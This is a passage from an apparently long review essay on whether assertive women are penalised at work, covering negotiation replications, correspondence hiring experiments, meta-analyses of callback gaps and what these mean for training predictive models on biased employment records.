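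This result is appealing because it suggests that women can negotiate as hard as men and choose not to when it looks risky. But it depends on a statistical interaction, which small experiments estimate poorly.

Mazei, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining gender differences in negotiation*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could with a larger sample and did not find the interaction. Women expected worse evaluations and asked for lower salaries than men did, whether they were negotiating for themselves or for a friend. FORRT lists the outcome as mixed.

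To measure expected backlash, the researchers asked participants to name the salary request at which they thought the other side would begin to react badly to them. A lower figure means the participant expected a bad reaction to a smaller request. The averages below come from the replication's online supplement, *Gender Differences in Negotiation*, and cover the roughly 460 participants who passed the attention checks.

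| | Woman, for herself | Man, for himself | Woman, for a friend | Man, for a friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request expected to cause backlash | $55,832 | $58,343 | $54,806 | $55,885 |
| First salary request | $54,536 | $58,062 | $53,378 | $56,571 |

Women asked for $3,526 less than men when negotiating for themselves and $3,193 less when negotiating for a friend. The interaction is only $332, but its standard error is $1,463. The data are therefore compatible with the gap growing by about $2,500 when people negotiate for a friend, or shrinking by about $3,200, which would nearly close it. The replication does not support the original interaction, but it is not precise enough to rule one out.

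Some of the other measures fit the original theory better. The gap in expected backlash was smaller for those negotiating for a friend, though not significantly. A separate questionnaire on fear of backlash showed the predicted interaction, with women more fearful than men only when negotiating for themselves. But participants filled it in after the researchers had told them about the 2010 findings, which may have influenced their answers.

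Among people negotiating for themselves, expected backlash statistically accounted for about $1,700 of the $3,526 gap in requests. This is some evidence that women who expect a penalty ask for less because of it, but it isn't proof, because the researchers did not vary the expectation. Participants gave both the request and the expectation in dollars, and someone who thought the going rate was lower would tend to give lower figures for both. The women negotiating for themselves had set lower targets than the men before the bargaining started ($59,594 against $62,451), a difference that Amanatullah and Morris had not found. Both sexes would settle for almost exactly the same minimum.

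About half of the participants reported being suspicious of the setting. Among the rest, the gap in expected backlash was nearly as large as in the full sample but no longer statistically significant, and expected backlash no longer explained any difference in requests. These results are little evidence either way, because only about 250 people remained and at least one of the women made an extremely high request.

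Outside the laboratory, women seem to have the same worry. *Beliefs about the Gender Gap in Salary Negotiations*, a working paper, reports a survey of 4,300 women, 1,000 men and 105 human resources managers in the United States. Accurate information about the gap in negotiating changed what people believed about it, but did not make them keener to take a negotiation course or willing to pay more for salary data. The researchers think this is probably because women expect employers to react badly. The managers also thought that women who negotiate fare worse, which suggests that the women have some grounds for this expectation, though a manager's opinion is weaker evidence than a measured penalty.

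The evidence that women expect a penalty is thus stronger than the evidence that it disappears when they speak for others. Mazei and colleagues could not test whether the expectation is correct, because that depends on how evaluators react, and their participants bargained with a program that followed a fixed script.

### What holding back does to the records

If people change their behaviour to avoid a penalty, an organisation's records may not show the penalty. Suppose 100 equally good women are thinking of asking for a rise. Fifty have managers who would rate them 5.0 whether they asked or not. The other fifty have managers who would rate them 5.0 if they kept quiet and 4.0 if they asked. If the women know their managers well, only the first fifty will ask. The average rating in the records will then be 5.0 both for women who asked and for women who didn't, and an analyst would conclude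 that asking doesn't lower women's ratings. If all 100 had asked, their average would have been 4.5.

A model trained on these records would make the same mistake. It would also have few cases to learn from where most women hold back, so its estimates for assertive women would be less reliable than those for assertive men. More data of the same kind would make the estimates for women more reliable but would not correct the mistake, because the missing ratings belong to women who had good reason not to ask.

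Holding back can also create a pay gap when nobody has judged men and women differently. If an employer offered everyone $50,000 and settled halfway between that and each applicant's first request, the average first requests of people negotiating for themselves in the replication would result in $52,268 for a woman and $54,031 for a man. The employer would have applied the same rule to both, and the payroll records would be accurate. But a model that treated salary as a measure of a worker's value would still learn to value the woman less, and a language model that learned typical requests from such figures could advise her to ask for less.

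An analyst also can't assume that everyone who doesn't ask for higher pay is afraid to. Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021), in *Are Women Less Likely to Ask than Men Partly Because They Work Fewer Hours?*, argue that shorter working weeks may explain part of the difference in how often men and women ask. A payroll file might include those hours, but it is unlikely to show who considered asking and decided against it.

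## Experiments on assertive behaviour with real jobs and real money

Most experiments that found a penalty for assertive women asked participants to judge a stranger for a job that did not exist. Participants lost nothing by turning down a good candidate, so they may have judged differently from an employer with a vacancy to fill.

Few experiments vary both the sex and the assertiveness of the person being evaluated and use evaluators who gain or lose by their response. The clearest examples are one with employers, two with online workers hired for a task, and one with people playing a game for money. Only the first involved employers filling ordinary vacancies, and it found that a masculine personality slightly helped women. These experiments therefore don't support the claim that field experiments show a hiring penalty for assertive women. Correspondence experiments that vary only the applicant's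 sex are much more common, but they cannot measure the effect of assertiveness.

### Competitive and gentle job applicants

In *Is It Sex or Personality?* (2004), Doris Weichselbaumer asked whether women miss out on traditionally male jobs because employers assume they have the wrong personality. If so, a woman who shows that she has the right personality should do as well as a man with the same qualifications. Weichselbaumer answered job advertisements with applications from equally qualified men and women, and varied the personality the applications conveyed. She counted traits such as ambition, competitiveness and dominance as masculine, and gentleness, cheerfulness and friendliness as feminine.

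Weichselbaumer found only minor signs that a masculine personality slightly reduced the unfavourable treatment of women in typically male occupations, and women still fared worse than men. Employers did not seem to penalise women for describing themselves as forceful, but doubts about women's forcefulness explained little of their disadvantage.

Her argument depends on comparing a masculine woman with a traditional woman and with a man, but measuring the interaction effect also requires a gentle, friendly man.

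A later experiment in London has the same gap. Drydakis, Sidiropoulou and colleagues (2017), in *Masculine vs Feminine Personality Traits and Women's Employment Outcomes in Britain*, sent pairs of applications from fictitious female students to employers with entry-level vacancies. One woman described herself as a competitive leader willing to take risks, and listed hiking and chess as hobbies. The other called herself gentle, friendly and affectionate, and liked flower arranging and making jewellery. The competitive woman was 4.3 percentage points more likely to get an interview, and had an advantage in education and social services as well as in business.

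Employers who invited the competitive woman were also advertising slightly better-paid jobs, averaging £27,261 a year against £26,148. These were advertised salaries, so the result does not mean that an employer would have paid her more for the same job.

Because every applicant was a woman, the experiment cannot test for a double standard, and competitive men might have gained more. The competitive woman may also have looked better qualified, since more employers want leadership than a liking for flower arranging.

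An experiment with all four kinds of applicant would need to be very large. Suppose that employers reply to one application in five, and that assertive wording raises women's chances by 4.3 percentage points less than men's. A researcher would need to send about 11,000 separate applications to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

### Criticism from male and female managers

Assertiveness at work also includes telling people their work is not good enough. Abel (2019), in *Do Workers Discriminate against Female Bosses?*, hired 2,700 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They earned $1.75 for transcribing shop receipts and believed the firm was real. Each had a fictitious manager with a male or female name.

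After transcribing four receipts, 60 per cent of the workers got a message from the manager. Those who had done better than average read that the manager was pleased. The others read that the manager was "disappointed by your effort and attention to detail" and that their lack of commitment would harm the firm's services. Everyone then transcribed three more receipts and answered questions about the job. To find the effect of criticism, Martin Abel compared the criticised workers with below-average workers who got no message.

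| Effect of criticism | From a man | From a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Would work for the firm again | −5.0 points | −9.9 points |
| Satisfaction with the job (1 to 6) | −0.37 | −0.64 |
| Importance of the task (1 to 6) | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| Transcription score (average 11.7) | −0.45 | −0.21 |
| Receipts added up voluntarily | −2.3 points | −0.6 points |

Criticism lowered workers' opinion of the job about twice as much when it came from a woman. This gap is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for any of the three attitudes measured, but it is for an index combining them. Praise had almost no effect, whoever gave it. The interaction between the manager's sex and behaviour is in the direction the claim predicts. Part of it arose because workers who heard nothing from their manager were slightly happier under a woman, so criticism from a woman lowered opinions from a higher starting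 point.

Effort showed no such pattern, as workers criticised by a woman transcribed as well as those criticised by a man. If anything, men criticised by other men tried less hard. Abel suggests that workers kept up their effort because criticism warned them that the firm might reject their work, which can lose a Mechanical Turk worker future jobs. That cannot be the whole explanation, because there was also no gap in how much workers did of an optional task, adding up the prices, which the instructions said would not affect pay.

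The workers were mostly rating the job and the firm. When Abel asked about the message itself, men rated the same criticism 0.3 standard deviations less accurate if a woman had sent it, while women rated it equally accurate whether a man or a woman had sent it. This difference between male and female workers could be due to chance.

Abel thinks criticism surprised workers more when it came from a woman. In a separate survey of 303 people, 32 per cent associated giving criticism with male managers and 13 per cent with female ones. He found no sign that workers paid less attention to women, and they spent slightly longer on a woman's message. He also gave an Implicit Association Test to 830 workers, and those with stronger unconscious stereotypes did not react worse to criticism from a woman. Rudman and Glick had suggested, based on 27 students, that such stereotypes drive the penalty. Abel's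 result counts against this, though the two tests measured different associations. Workers in their twenties showed no bias against women who criticised them.

The result was not replicated in India. Abel and Buchman (2020), in *The Effect of Manager Gender and Performance Feedback*, used the same design with Indian online workers, 2,228 of them according to the World Bank's 2026 catalogue entry for the data. Criticism made these workers somewhat less happy with the job but also made them work harder, and the manager's sex changed neither effect. Differences in what workers expect from a boss might explain the contrast, but so might chance, because the American results were close to the threshold for statistical significance.

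### The same advice in bolder language

In *Follow my Lead*, Manian and Sheth (2020) tested whether people take advice less readily from a woman who talks up her abilities. They recruited 435 students at the University of California, Merced, and then repeated the experiment with 576 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants played ten rounds of a game in which they picked a number from 1 to 4 and a computer responded. Picking 4 earned the most on average, 573 points against 465 for the next best choice, but it could lose in any single round. Participants did not see these averages. The researchers converted the points from one round into cash.

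Each participant had a team leader, who always played 4 and advised them to do the same. The leaders were a real man and a real woman who had made identical choices in an earlier session. Shanthi Manian and Ketki Sheth wrote the leaders' messages in three styles. Self-deprecating leaders doubted their own choice and said the participant was probably better at solving problems. Neutral leaders only gave the advice. Self-promoting leaders praised their own analytical skills and told participants to trust them.

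The table shows how many percentage points each step up in assertiveness added to the share of participants who followed the advice. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of interactions reasonably compatible with the data.

| | Male leader | Female leader | Interaction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | +6.7 | +8.4 | +1.7 | −4.8 to +8.1 |
| Rounds 1 to 3 | +9.5 | +10.2 | +0.6 | −4.3 to +5.6 |
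| All rounds | +2.5 | +4.9 | +2.5 | −1.7 to +6.6 |

Assertive language helped both men and women, especially early on, when participants had little else to judge the advice by. The estimated benefit was slightly larger for women. The first-round data are also compatible with a woman gaining nearly 5 points less than a man from each step, which would cancel most of the benefit. The data from all ten rounds are compatible with at most a much smaller penalty.

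Across all three styles, participants followed men and women at similar rates. Manian and Sheth could rule out an average gap of more than 5.1 points against female leaders, but that limit does not apply to the penalty for assertiveness.

Participants also rated their leader's likeability, including whether they had enjoyed working with the leader and found them approachable. Self-promoting women did no worse than self-promoting men. Participants gave neutral leaders better overall ratings than self-deprecating or self-promoting ones, regardless of the leader's sex.

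Participants expected a bias against female leaders that did not appear. Manian and Sheth offered the Mechanical Turk workers a bonus for accurately predicting how many others would follow the leader's first piece of advice. On average, they predicted 69 per cent for a male leader and 61 per cent for a female one. The actual rate was about 1 point higher for women, a statistically insignificant difference. The workers also overestimated the rate for both sexes, since only about 27 per cent of participants followed the first piece of advice. They did not expect assertiveness to put women at a greater disadvantage, as they predicted a gap of 7 points for self-promoting leaders and 11 points for self-deprecating ones.

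When the researchers asked participants which messages they would send as leaders, 43 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women chose the self-promoting ones. Women would therefore win fewer followers if leaders could choose their own style, even though participants responded to the same words in the same way whether the leader was a man or a woman.

### Angry messages to managers

Chakraborty and Serra (2023), in *Gender and Leadership in Organisations*, studied what happens when employees can answer back. They recruited 417 participants at Southern Methodist University and put them into groups of three, usually two men and a woman. One member became the manager and decided before each stage which of the other two would get the high wage and which the low one. The researchers picked one stage for payment, in which the high wage was worth about $13 and the low one about $3. Everyone also earned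 money by finding words in puzzles, and men and women did equally well at this.

In one version of the experiment, the low-paid worker could reply to the manager with a message and up to five angry emojis. Female managers were about as likely as male managers to get at least one emoji, but they got more emojis. After Priyanka Chakraborty and Danila Serra controlled for the kind of message the manager had sent, the difference was about one emoji per decision. Low-paid workers also questioned the decision in 17 per cent of their messages to women and 6 per cent of those to men.

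These results concern how people treat women in charge, but they do not isolate the effect of assertiveness. Every manager had to disappoint someone, but each chose whom to disappoint and how to word the message. In this version, women praised low-paid workers more, while men more often explained their decision or encouraged competition. Sorting the messages into seven types accounts for only part of such differences. The comparison also included only 35 managers.

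The mix of men and women in each group could also have distorted the comparison. In a typical group, a female manager had two male workers, while a male manager had one man and one woman. Female workers sent more emojis than male workers (2.3 against 1.2 on average), which should have raised the count for male managers. That makes the higher count for female managers harder to dismiss, though only about 21 of the workers were women.

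The prospect of angry replies put some women off being manager. Almost everyone wanted the job when workers could not reply, but when they could, 95 per cent of men and 78 per cent of women did. In a follow-up survey, women scored higher than men on fear of negative judgement, but they did not expect significantly more anger towards female managers than men expected towards male managers. The women who held back may therefore have minded hostility more than men did, without expecting more of it.

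Chakraborty and Serra acknowledge that employees in real organisations can do much worse than send an angry emoji, including filing formal complaints, sabotaging work and abusing the manager. They argue that a gender gap in such a mild reaction points to larger gaps in severe ones. This is uncertain, because an employee who files a complaint takes a greater risk than a student who clicks on an angry face. Chakraborty and Serra also told workers that the manager had earned the post through performance, which removed a common source of resentment. A woman whose colleagues doubt that she deserved her promotion might face more hostility than these managers did.

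### Experiments since 2024

Recent work has come closer to varying both sex and assertiveness in hiring, but mostly online. *The Impact of Gender Information on Hiring Decisions* (2026), a *Management Science* paper, describes an experiment with 4,674 participants in which candidates set their own performance targets and employers used those targets to decide whom to hire. A high target is a claim about one's own ability. Only some employers knew the candidates' sex, so comparing the two groups of employers can show whether that knowledge changes how they respond to a given target. However, because candidates chose their targets, the experiment did not assign assertiveness at random.

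*Agentic Women and Workplace Bias*, an entry in a registry of planned experiments, describes a more direct test. Evaluators rank CVs that vary in the candidate's sex and in what they reveal about the candidate's character. The design separates dominance from confidence, assertiveness, diligence and independence, and compares entry-level with more influential posts. It could show whether evaluators object to assertiveness itself or, as Koenig's survey of stereotypes suggested, only to dominance.

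Outside hiring, Chen and Ingram (2026), in *How culturally gendered identities shape women's professional networks*, combined field and experimental data on whom people choose as professional contacts. People were more likely to choose women whose identities had more masculine elements, and rated them as more competent and no less likeable. This is further evidence that masculine traits can help women, but a masculine identity is broader than assertive behaviour.

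### How the results compare with hypothetical cases

The experiments with something at stake agree with Williams and Tiedens's pooled results on some outcomes and conflict with them on others.

| Outcome | Pooled experiments on dominance | Experiments with something at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Liking and satisfaction | Women lose more (d = −0.19) | Women lose more after criticism in the United States (Abel), but not in India (Abel and Buchman) or for self-promotion (Manian and Sheth) |
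| Competence and compliance | No difference (d = 0.02) | No difference in effort (Abel) or in following advice (Manian and Sheth) |
| Hiring | Women lose more (d = −0.58) | Women gain slightly in male occupations (Weichselbaumer) |

The results for advice are unsurprising. People follow a leader partly because they think the leader knows the answer, and raters in the pooled experiments thought dominant women were as competent as dominant men. The lack of a likeability penalty in the advice experiment is more interesting.

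Money may explain some of the conflict between these findings. Participants lost points if prejudice led them to ignore a woman's good advice, while Abel's workers lost nothing by complaining about the job. But participants in Manian and Sheth's experiment also lost nothing by rating a leader as unlikeable, and they did not penalise self-promoting women in those ratings either.

Financial stakes do not always reduce bias. Beaconhouse's *Understanding Gender Discrimination by Managers* summarises an experiment with 3,600 employees in 250 schools. Principals showed gender bias in ratings that determined a teacher's raise, but not in vignettes or in ratings that had no financial consequences. It probably matters whose money is at stake, since a player who ignores good advice loses their own money, but a principal who gives a woman a smaller raise may not. The experiment did not vary assertiveness,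 so it suggests that vignettes can miss bias but is not evidence of a penalty for assertive women.

The strength of the behaviour fits the pattern better. Manian and Sheth took their self-promoting phrases from sample cover letters provided by university careers services, and only 20 per cent of the participants who read them thought the leader too assertive. The competitive applicant in Rudman and Glick's experiment was much blunter, and Abel's managers told people on screen that their work was disappointing. Williams and Tiedens likewise found a likeability penalty for explicit dominance but not for implicit dominance. If this explanation is right, women can safely use the ordinary language of job applications, but risk a penalty when they openly make demands or criticise. The Indian results are an exception, since the same blunt criticism produced no gender gap there.

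Brief contact is a weakness of both kinds of experiment. Abel's workers read one message from their manager, and Manian and Sheth's participants knew their leader as a cartoon face with a name. Chakraborty and Serra's groups stayed together for five stages, but within a single session of up to 90 minutes. None of these evaluators worked with an assertive woman for a year, during which a first impression might fade or resentment might build.

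The evidence on hiring is the thinnest and the most conflicting. The large penalty in the pooled experiments comes mainly from people who weren't actually hiring anyone, and Weichselbaumer's small gain for women comes from a single experiment that was not designed to measure the interaction. Both results could be right. Rudman and Glick found a penalty for the competitive woman only when the job also required niceness, and an employer filling a post in a male occupation may care more about drive than warmth. Employers screening written applications also see less of the applicant than people watching a video, and a woman who calls herself competitive on paper may still come across as warm when they meet her.

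## Job application experiments that vary only the applicant's sex

Researchers have run dozens of job application experiments that, unlike Weichselbaumer's, varied only the applicant's sex. These experiments test whether employers treat equally qualified men and women differently before they know how the applicants behave.

### How a correspondence experiment works

The researcher picks advertised vacancies and writes CVs for fictitious applicants with similar education and experience. A computer randomly gives each CV a man's or a woman's name. The researcher sends the applications, often one from each sex to the same employer, and records every callback, meaning a positive reply such as an invitation to interview. The callback gap is the percentage of women who got a callback minus the percentage of men who did.

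According to Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, the first job application experiment to vary only the applicant's sex seems to be one from 1986. Its researchers sent 1,982 CVs to 991 vacancies in Victoria, Australia, and women got interviews 2.4 percentage points less often than men. More than 70 such experiments now exist.

Because the names are assigned at random, the gap cannot arise from men and women applying for different jobs or having different records. However, it is a net figure, so discrimination against men and against women can cancel out. Suppose that out of 1,000 employers, 100 would invite only the woman, 100 only the man, and 800 would treat the two alike. The gap would be zero, even though one employer in five discriminates.

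The experiment ends when the employer replies, since a fictitious applicant can't attend an interview. Researchers therefore don't learn who gets the job, what it pays or who is later promoted. Galos and Coppock give the example of a firm that invites equal numbers of men and women to meet a quota, then judges them differently at the interview. The employer also never sees the applicant argue, negotiate or give orders, so women who assert themselves in person could face a large penalty even if men and women receive callbacks at the same rate.

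Researchers also cannot infer the employer's reasons from the gap. Even when a CV lists detailed qualifications, employers can use the name to guess at things the CV omits. Economists once hoped that such detail would rule out every explanation except dislike.

### Unequal spread

In the early 1990s, James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that such guesses could produce a misleading gap if employers believed that one sex varied more than the other, even if they thought equally well of both on average.

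Suppose employers believe that men and women with a certain CV would both score 60 out of 100 at the job on average, with a standard deviation of 10 for men and 5 for women. If the job requires a score of 70, employers will expect 16 per cent of the men and 2 per cent of the women to be good enough. An employer who interviews anyone with at least a 10 per cent chance of being good enough will call back only the men. If the job requires only 50, employers will expect 84 per cent of the men and 98 per cent of the women to be good enough, and an employer who wants to be 90 per cent sure will call back only the women.

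The same beliefs can therefore produce a gap that favours either men or women, depending on how good a CV the researcher wrote. By the economists' definition this is still discrimination, because the employer treats two people with the same CV differently. But the gap does not show that the employer thinks less of women in general, and it might reverse for stronger or weaker applicants.

In 2012, David Neumark proposed a correction for experiments that also vary the quality of the CVs. In the example, a qualification worth 5 points moves men by half a standard deviation and women by a full one. If employers value the qualification equally in both sexes, the ratio of these effects gives the ratio of the two spreads. A statistical model can then separate the effect of unequal spread from that of unequal average treatment. Neumark and Judith Rich later applied the correction to existing experiments,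 and the evidence of discrimination weakened considerably in about half of the hiring experiments.

Assertive wording could not serve as the qualification, because the claim is that employers value it differently in men and women. Unequal spread could also mislead a researcher who varied both sex and assertiveness, because assertiveness could change men's and women's callbacks by different amounts even if employers valued it equally in both. The researcher could then mistake this interaction for a double standard.

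### Callbacks from 1976 to 2020

*On the Trajectory of Discrimination* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2023) is the largest summary of these experiments. It pools 244 results from 85 experiments conducted between 1976 and 2020, covering 361,645 applications. The researchers preregistered the analysis and recruited a "red team" of independent experts to look for faults in it. They included unpublished experiments, which reduces publication bias.

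The results are expressed as odds ratios. The odds of a callback are the number of applicants who get one divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio here is the men's odds divided by the women's. The ratios in the table come from *Anti-women bias in job application outcomes has declined over time* (Dolan, 2024). The last column converts them into callback rates for an employer that calls back 20 per cent of women.

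| Type of job | Odds ratio | Men's callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 0.91 | 18.5% |
| Typically female | 0.75 | 15.8% |
| Typically male or mixed | 0.97 | 19.5% |

The 0.97, which indicates almost equal treatment in typically male and mixed jobs, is an average over 44 years in which the gap changed. Before 1991, employers favoured men, particularly in male-dominated jobs. From 2009, men no longer had this advantage and, if anything, women had a slight one. The bias against men in typically female jobs stayed about the same throughout.

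This trend comes from comparing different experiments, and researchers did not approach the same kinds of employer in every decade. Most experiments date from after 2005 and took place in Europe or North America, so the early estimates rest on less data and the recent ones may not hold elsewhere. Michael Schaerer told Dolan that employers in some industries and countries will still discriminate against women or against men, whatever the average.

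Schaerer and colleagues also asked 312 scientists and 499 American adults to predict the results. Both groups rightly expected bias against women to have declined, but they thought much of it remained. They also expected bias against men in typically female jobs to have faded, which it had not. Unsafe Science's *No Evidence for Workplace Sex Discrimination*, a post on a blog highly critical of research on bias, reports that for 2009 to 2020, members of the public guessed that men were about three times as likely as women to get a callback, and scientists guessed twice as likely. Scientists who had published on gender did no better than the rest. The post treats odds ratios as if they compared probabilities, so these figures are approximate, but the error is large either way. Manian and Sheth's participants also overestimated bias against women when they predicted that people would follow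 women's advice less often.

### How an occupation's gender mix predicts the bias

Galos and Coppock see little point in a single average, because it depends on which occupations researchers happened to choose. They obtained data from 57 experiments, of which 37 favoured women and 20 favoured men, with an average advantage for women of 1.2 percentage points. They then split each experiment by occupation and looked up the share of women among people doing that work, where possible in the same country and year. A line fitted through the 298 resulting callback gaps gives

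predicted gap = −3.02 + 8.15 × share of women

The line predicts that women's callback rate is 3.02 points lower than men's in an occupation with no women and 5.13 points higher in one with only women. The predicted rates are equal where women make up 37 per cent of workers. The slope has a standard error of 1.50 and stayed between 7.5 and 8.7 when Galos and Coppock allowed for differences between countries, years or experiments. Single experiments are usually too small to detect the slope. Galos and Coppock could estimate it in 37 experiments, and it was significant in only seven.

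The line may also explain why Schaerer and colleagues found no recent bias against women in typically male and mixed jobs combined. It predicts a 1-point advantage, approximately, for women in an occupation where half the workers are women, which would offset some of the bias against them in the most male-dominated occupations.

The pattern is consistent with descriptive stereotypes, since employers may doubt that a man suits a job they associate with women as readily as they doubt that a woman suits a job they associate with men. It also agrees with Weichselbaumer's finding that women fared worse in typically male occupations. Galos and Coppock do not claim that an occupation's gender mix causes the bias, because the same forces could produce both. The two may also reinforce each other. In the theoretical model in *Preferences, Discrimination, and Occupational Segregation* (Bahal, Feld and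 Shrivastava, 2026), workers face more discrimination where their sex is scarce, so they avoid those occupations, and their sex becomes scarcer still. Women lose more from this than men, because male-dominated occupations tend to pay more.

Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, pooled 37 American experiments from 1990 to 2022, with 243,202 applications. They used only one country because, they argue, labour markets and policies differ so much between countries that pooling them makes it hard to isolate the effect of occupation. They too found no significant gap overall, and the gender mix of the occupation again predicted the bias.

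The gender mix is nevertheless a poor predictor of the gap in any single occupation. After allowing for chance, the gaps in Galos and Coppock's data vary around the line with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. For an occupation where a fifth of the workers are women, the line predicts a gap of −1.4. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about a third of such occupations would still favour women. The sociologist Jill Yavorsky describes an example in The Society Pages. In her experiment, employers tended to discriminate against whichever sex was less common in the job, but she found no bias against women who applied for entry-level middle-class jobs in male-dominated fields.

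### Differences between large employers

Employers also differ from one another. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They applied for up to 125 vacancies at each company, each in a different county, and sent eight applications per vacancy. About 24 per cent of applicants heard from the employer within 30 days. The rates for men and women were almost identical, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an average gap of more than about 0.6 percentage points in either direction.

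The gaps at individual companies varied far more than that. Kline and colleagues estimated how much of this variation was due to chance and subtracted it. The remaining standard deviation was 2.7 points, with companies spread roughly evenly on either side of zero. They got almost the same figure by checking whether companies that favoured one sex in some states also favoured the same sex in others, which is hard to attribute to chance.

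The 20 per cent of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the callbacks lost to gender discrimination. Industry explained about half of the variation between companies. Clothing shops tended to favour women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men, though less strongly.

It was much harder to tell which companies discriminated. With 1,000 applications to a company and a contact rate of 24 per cent, the standard error of the company's estimated gap is about 2.7 points, as large as the standard deviation of the true gaps. Kline and colleagues limited false alarms to 5 per cent of the companies they flagged, and could then flag only one company, a clothing retailer, for discriminating against men and none for discriminating against women. A test of all the companies together nevertheless indicated that some discriminated against women.

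The effect of the applicant's sex also differed by race, which the overall average does not show. A woman's name raised the contact rate by 0.7 points for applicants with distinctively White names and lowered it by 0.7 points for those with distinctively Black names. Neither effect is clearly different from zero on its own, but the difference between them is statistically significant.

### Two experiments on hiring scientists

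Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2012) asked 127 biologists, chemists and physicists at American universities to assess a student applying for a job as a laboratory manager. They all read the same application, with either a man's or a woman's name on it. They rated the woman less competent and less hireable and were less willing to mentor her. On average they proposed to pay her about $26,500 and the man about $30,200.

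Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci (2015) ran five experiments in which about 870 academics in science and engineering judged applicants for tenure-track posts, the usual route to a permanent professorship in the United States. When a man and a woman had identical records, the academics put the woman first about twice as often as the man. In a follow-up, *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring*, Ceci and Williams (2015) found that women had no such advantage over men with stronger records.

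The quality of the applicants could explain the contradiction. The student in the first experiment had a mixed record, while Williams and Ceci's candidates were outstanding. A stereotype can influence a judgement more when the record is ambiguous. Heckman and Siegelman's argument would also imply the same reversal if academics believed that women vary less than men.

A replication has since made both explanations less convincing. *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?* (Honeycutt, Lewis and colleagues, 2025), a registered report, repeated the 2012 experiment with the same materials. More than 1,100 academics took part across three studies, about nine times as many as in the original, and they favoured the woman. The application was the same, so its quality cannot explain the change. Attitudes may have shifted after 2012, or the original result may have been largely due to chance.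 Academics may also have become more careful about how they answer such questions. Unlike employers in a correspondence experiment, they were not filling a real vacancy.

Unsafe Science's *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring*, by a co-author of the replication, lists three experiments on academics that found more bias against women than against men, and seven that found the reverse. The three had 616 participants in total and the seven had about 15,000. The post concludes from this that over 95 per cent of the evidence shows bias against men. But one experiment supplied about 9,000 of the 15,000, and counting participants hides differences between fields. In one of the three experiments that found bias against women, physicists favoured men while biologists favoured neither sex.

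The post also cites records of real appointments from 1995 to 2003, in which women made up 26 per cent of applicants for biology jobs and received 34 per cent of the offers. Ceci and Williams caution that the women in such records may have been better qualified than the men. On balance, the experiments suggest that academics now tend to favour a woman over an equally qualified man, at least when they judge on paper, but not in every field.

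### Opposite biases in one set of labels

Applicants in a correspondence experiment are equal on paper, so a gap in callbacks measures label bias fairly directly for any model that learns from callbacks. But a single gap for the whole dataset can be badly misleading.

If a company recruits for two occupations, one in which 10 per cent of workers are women and one in which 64 per cent are, Galos and Coppock's line predicts that women's callback rate will be 2.2 points lower than men's in the first and 2.2 points higher in the second. The company's records would then be biased against women for one job and against men for the other. But if it received equal numbers of applications for each and tested all its recruiters together, it would find no gap and might conclude that the records were safe to train a model on. A developer who knew only about the first job and added 2.2 points to every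 woman's predicted chance of a callback would correct the bias in that job and double it in the second.

The developer therefore has to measure the direction of the bias separately for each job, preferably at the employer whose records will train the model. Kline and colleagues found that, once they accounted for differences between companies, the remaining differences between job titles were no larger than chance would produce. The jobs they studied were all entry-level posts at very large firms, so job titles may matter more elsewhere.

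If an employer calls back a fifth of applicants, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points between men and women with 80 per cent probability takes between 5,000 and 6,000 applications for that one job. Few employers could collect so many, and guessing the bias from the occupation's gender mix would often get its direction wrong. A bias measured in callbacks also might not apply to other labels for the same job, such as performance reviews, because a manager who writes a review has seen how the employee behaves.

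## Ratings and reviews recorded at work and in universities

Employers judge their employees in yearly ratings, written reviews and decisions about pay. These appraisals also influence who gets which work and who loses their job, as *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions* (2026) points out. Universities hold similar records about teachers, most of them filled in by students. These records are plentiful and often digital, so they make convenient labels for a predictive model.

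These evaluators have seen the person at work, but nobody assigned the behaviour, and most records contain only someone's opinion of it.

### What can count as identical behaviour

To show that a man and a woman got different ratings for the same conduct, a researcher using such records needs a proxy for how each of them behaved, and no proxy can fully rule out that their conduct differed.

MacNell, Driscoll and Hunt (2015) came closest to a controlled comparison. They had online instructors swap names, so that students rated the same teacher as a man or as a woman. The sample was small, however, so ordinary differences between groups of students could look like an effect of the name. The instructors also knew which name they were using and may have taught slightly differently under each.

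Mengel, Sauermann and Zölitz (2019) studied teaching evaluations by students who were randomly assigned to instructors. Random assignment stops one instructor from attracting more generous students than another. The instructors may still have taught differently, so a difference between a woman's ratings and a man's could reflect their teaching.

Turban, Freeman and Waber (2017) had employees wear sensors and found that men and women behaved similarly but were promoted at different rates. Employees who behaved similarly by this measure may not have been equally assertive. For example, two people can attend the same meeting while one presses for a bigger budget and the other takes notes.

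Correll and colleagues (2020) addressed assertiveness more directly by examining how managers described and valued assertive conduct in men's and women's reviews. But when a manager calls a woman forceful, the word may describe the manager's own reaction as much as her conduct.

Researchers can also compare two judgements that the same supervisor made of the same employee. This can show whether a gap between men's and women's ratings depends on what the supervisor had to judge, but it does not control for differences in how the men and women behaved.

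### Performance and potential at a retailer

In *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, Benson, Li and Shue (2022) took this approach with 29,809 management-track employees in the American operations of a large retail chain. The data run from 2011 to 2015 and cover over 4,000 stores and the corporate headquarters. Women made up 41 per cent of these employees.

Each year, supervisors rated their staff from 1 to 3 on performance and potential, using a Nine Box grid, a common tool for planning promotions. Performance means what the employee has already achieved, such as meeting a sales target or limiting stock lost to theft. Potential means what the employee could contribute in future, in the same job or a bigger one, and supervisors get little guidance on how to judge it. In interviews that Benson and colleagues cite, even the people who gave potential ratings considered them highly subjective.

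A district meeting could adjust the ratings afterwards but rarely did. The company didn't show employees their ratings, but a manager with a vacancy would often ask the human resources department for a list of people with good ratings.

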